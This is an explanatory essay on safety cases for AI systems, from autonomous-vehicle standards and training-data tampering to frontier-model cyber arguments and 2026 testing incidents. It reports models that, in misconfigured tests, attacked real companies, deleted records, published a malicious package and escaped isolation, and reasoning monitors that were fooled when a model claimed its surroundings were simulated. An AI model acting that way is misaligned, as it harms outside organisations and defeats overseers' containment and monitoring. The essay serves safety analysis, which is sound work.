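*Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, recommends looking for such attacks during the hazard analysis. The paper is part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems and follows PAS 11281, a 2018 British code of practice. Under the code, security concerns can change the system's boundaries, the list of other systems that affect safety, the people and organisations involved, and whether the design's safety assumptions are valid. For a learned component, those organisations include the company that labels the training images, even though it supplies no parts for the car.

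A trial of a security-informed Hazop on a research vehicle concentrated on the connections into and out of its machine-learning components. The analysis assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system, since anyone can buy a car and practise on it. It found credible threats wherever an attacker could modify the inputs or outputs of those components. Forged data sent to the program that sets the target speed could make the vehicle drive into obstacles that its laser sensor had already detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping is dangerous.

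One recommendation was to check that the camera feed is live and the image is of good quality. That would detect a broken cable or a blinded lens, but not stickers on a stop sign, because the image would still be sharp. The vehicle was also a prototype not built to automotive standards, so the findings are weak evidence about cars on sale. Bloomfield and colleagues expect industry to find the code challenging.

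ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and a separate managed life cycle for its data sets. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. An altered road sign does cause an inadequate output, but the team needs the industry's separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, to judge how capable an attacker the car must withstand. A carmaker could follow both and still have nobody checking that the training images are the ones the safety team approved.

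In AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, developers build the safety argument in stages alongside the model. Among other things, they must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. These checks work well against careless errors but can miss deliberate tampering. If an attacker has altered 100 images in a million and a reviewer inspects 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing an altered image is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, and the reviewer would probably mistake it for a labelling error. The safety case therefore also needs a security claim about who could change the data between collection and training, with evidence such as signed records of each version.

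### The 2024 argument that a model cannot help hackers

A car has a limited job, so a team can work through its hazards one connection at a time. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, cannot list everything customers will do with them. These companies' early safety arguments were mostly about what a model could not do.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. It runs roughly as follows:

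1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none from known kinds of attack and none from new kinds.
2. For known kinds, the developer lists the easiest ways to do serious harm. One is a person with technical training, but no security expertise, finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for this work. They are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string from a target system.
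4. Results show that such a person, using the model, still performs worse than an apprentice in cybersecurity.
5. The testers got the best out of the model, with good prompts, tools and extra training, and it did not underperform on purpose.

A developer may have nothing to test yet for new kinds of attack, so it instead promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly if the case fails.

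Several of the premises concern security, and the template treats them very differently.

| Premise | Place in the 2024 template |
|---|---|
| The tests represent real use | A stated claim, with evidence and defeaters |
| Nobody can remove the safeguards | Not needed, because the model is supposed to be harmless without them |
| Nobody has stolen the model's weights | Unstated, but the plan to take the model offline depends on it |
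| The tests cannot harm anyone outside | Outside its scope, which is the decision to deploy |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an openly released model because people can copy and redistribute it. A developer cannot effectively withdraw a stolen model either, for the same reason. Theft also weakens step 5. Goemans and colleagues note that a government might have a private collection of software flaws and train a model on it, which could make the model perform better than it did for the testers. The government would need the weights, or something close to them, to do that. The suggested remedy is a cautious threshold, which helps only if somebody has estimated how much the extra training could improve the model's performance.

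The template also includes a few assumptions without evidence, such as that weak testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons testers might underestimate a model. Reviewers can challenge this assumption because it is written down, but until someone checks it, it could still undermine the safety case. The template was a proof of concept, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which contains a similar sketch, does not claim that its argument would be sufficient either.

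This argument no longer works for the leading models. Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits from published patches for Xiao and colleagues, and a developer can hardly claim that such a model is unable to help hackers. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. The developer can argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model could do harm but reliably won't. The first alternative depends on the premise that nobody can remove the safeguards, which the inability argument didn't need. It also makes theft much more serious, since a thief can run the model without its surrounding filters.

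### What developers and regulators now say about the premises

The rules that deal most directly with stolen weights date from 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to state which attackers, including insiders, their security measures should withstand, much as a railway sets a security level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Neither rule by itself connects that protection to the safety claim that would fail if the weights were stolen.

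Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, rests on eight claims. They include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic describes weight security and the isolation of tests in an appendix, as measures that block harmful actions, but does not include them among the eight claims. The claim closest to security is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which would cover somebody corrupting a model on purpose.

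The premise that safeguards are running had already failed once. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and that it raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Operators need to test a classifier with a forbidden request now and then to check that it still works, as they would with a railway's message filter.

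*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares frontier AI safety cases with practice in safety-critical industries, emphasises that a safety case should run from the start of development to decommissioning. The 2024 template starts at deployment. This difference mattered in 2026, when models caused harm during the tests meant to provide evidence about them.

### Simulations that were connected to the internet

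Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' computers without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests built by one outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

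The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in tests of what a model can do. This is sensible in a sealed environment, but the testers had removed the safeguards because they trusted the isolation, so a single configuration error left neither barrier in place. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

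A further check, meant to catch the model's mistakes, would have had the same weakness because it relied on the model's own account of its surroundings. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

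Finding where the assumption had failed was also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had access, and the fourth incident was in that set. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A reliable inventory of test environments and their connections would have made the search much shorter.

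In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it also blamed the models for biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and for recklessness in pursuing a task. Both explanations seem right. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but a safety case also has to cover what happens when isolation fails. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

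Powell's treatment of doubtful assumptions can be used to compare the two remedies. Suppose that isolation fails in one test in 1,000. In a simulated replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If those figures applied to every such test, switching to the newer models would reduce the chance of harm from 8 in 10,000 tests to 3 in 10,000. Checking connections well enough to reduce isolation failures to one in 100,000 would lower it a hundredfold with either kind of model. The 30% figure is also doubtful, because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replica.

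Two other cases from the same summer show that a correct network setting would not always be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The failed assumption was that the model would stay within the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A claim that an environment is isolated therefore has to cover attempts by the tested model to break out.

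In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security as well as problems with the models. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### METR's review

Outsiders have begun to examine these arguments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"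 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This disagreement is bigger than the shared conclusion suggests. If the risk is low because models cannot yet do enough damage, the argument will fail once they can, and each new model brings that point closer. An argument from good safeguards might still hold for a more capable model, at least for a while. A manager who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the need to replace the first argument before it fails.

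Jurkovic and colleagues state at the start that their review was limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a railway would not normally let a supplier veto its assessor's report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access, including to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

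Some problems would remain even with more access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An assessor of signalling equipment can compare a calculated failure rate with the limit for SIL 4, but METR had no comparable limit and had to judge whether words such as "unlikely" were justified.

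### What carries over from railways and plant

AI testers could easily adopt the practice of testing a barrier. Before each run, someone could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. This check takes seconds and does not rely on the partner's description of the network. For the most capable models, testers could also use one-way gateways like those the FBI recommends for industrial plants.

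A security claim about model weights can have the same entries as one about a pump's signing key, but the response entry is harder to fill in. A hospital can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but a developer has no equivalent way to make a stolen model stop working. The safety case therefore has to explain why the harm after a theft would be tolerable, or else depend heavily on preventing theft.

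Other methods fail because the component may act in ways nobody specified. Engineers can list what an interlocking guarantees and check it against what other equipment assumes, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because its behaviour comes from training. In the 2026 tests, the most likely intruder was the model under test, which was already inside the zone. Security levels can partly describe such an intruder, since testers can measure a model's skills and decide which tools it gets. But the European railway guideline excludes insiders from its method, so the method does not cover a model operating inside the system.

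Tests are also weaker evidence for an AI model than for a pump, whose motor runs the same way on a test bench as on a ward if the load is the same. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The main disagreement in METR's (2026) March review of an earlier Anthropic report was about this possibility, called evaluation awareness, because it could weaken the alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation. Running more tests of the same kind would not help if the model recognises those too.

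A model's misbehaviour also has no stable rate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among about 141,000 transcripts, while the British institute found nine in 43. The two counts cover different models, tasks and degrees of harm, so neither can be used to predict the result of the next test. Safety engineers had the same difficulty with human attackers, so they assumed an attack would happen and asked what would still work.

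For AI, this means a safety case should take credit only for barriers that hold whatever the model does, just as a railway with one patchable channel and one sealed channel should take credit only for the sealed one. A developer can do this in a test laboratory, but it is much harder in ordinary use, because customers want models that can send email, change code and act on other people's systems, and a barrier that stopped all of this would remove most of what they pay for.
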